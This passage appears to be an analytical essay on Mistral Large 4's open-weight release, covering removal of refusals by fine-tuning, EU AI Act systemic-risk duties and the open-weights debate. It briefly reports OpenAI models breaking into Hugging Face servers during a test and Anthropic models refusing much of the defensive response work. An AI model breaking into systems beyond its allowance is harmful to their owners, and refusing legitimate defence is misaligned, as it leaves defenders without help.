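An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. Maier points out that anyone can fine-tune the safety training away, and that the refusal figures don't measure this. A more informative test would remove the refusals and then measure how much the model helps someone attack a real system. Mistral's Cyber Index score gives a partial answer, because the model already does much of this work without refusing. Maier also reports that Mistral had seen some cyber misuse on its own service and was adjusting the safeguards there, which won't affect copies that people run themselves.

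The model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, an earlier model, makes organisations that use the open weights in their products mainly responsible for safety measures, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. This works for a hospital or a bank, which knows its own risks and has a regulator, but it doesn't stop a criminal group from running its own copy without safety measures.

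### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The Commission can also classify a model this way for other reasons.

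Large 4 is probably near this threshold or above it. To reach 10²⁵ operations in two months, each of the 3,800 GPUs would have to perform about 500 trillion a second, roughly a fifth of the chip's rated maximum at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large training runs often exceed that rate. The model's size provides a second check. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 49 billion active parameters reaches the threshold after 34 trillion tokens. Other developers have trained on as much text. The reinforcement learning requires additional operations.

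Mistral's legal page lists the previous model, Large 3, as a general-purpose model without systemic risk. If Large 4 is classed as having systemic risk, Mistral has to evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect it from theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Customers and investors have reason to ask Mistral how it has classified Large 4, since these duties cost money and a mistake could bring a fine.

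The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Mistral signed it in 2025, but the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

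The law doesn't fit open-weight models well, since protecting weights from theft makes no sense once the developer has published them. According to GGI, a network of law and accounting firms, the EU guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and limits on the public release of parameters. GGI thinks Anthropic took this approach with its Mythos model. Mistral followed part of it by testing Large 4 with selected partners for three weeks, but gave up the other controls when it published the weights. The guidance doesn't ban publication, but it does mean that Mistral needs good evidence that a model is safe to release, because it can't fix a mistake afterward.

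The threshold may also change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, because it dates from 2023 and tens of models would soon exceed it. A higher threshold could exempt Large 4 from the stricter duties, but the model would be just as useful to an attacker.

### The dispute over open weights

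Mensch plays down apocalyptic risks from AI, according to Journal du Net. He may be right about Mistral's current models, which are well behind the most capable ones. But he runs a company that would lose much of its appeal if governments restricted open weights, so his opinion can't replace outside testing.

An incident in July supports the case for open weights. During a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and switched to an open model from Z.ai. Closed developers could reduce this problem by giving known security teams less restricted models, but a small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for access.

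Another defence is that holding back a single model no longer achieves much. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. On this view, governments should focus on fixing software faster.

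This argument is fairly strong for Large 4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already public and scores higher on the Cyber Index, so an attacker gains little from Mistral's release. Critics can reply that every developer could say the same about its next small improvement, and that many small improvements add up to a large one. Large 4 may also be better than DeepSeek's model at some tasks, such as the one on which it scored 82%.

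The argument gets weaker as Mistral improves. If Mensch is right and Mistral soon matches the best American models, there may be no equally capable model available to download by then. Mistral would have to choose between publishing weights that could help attackers in ways no public model yet can and keeping them closed, which would deny customers the control they are paying for.
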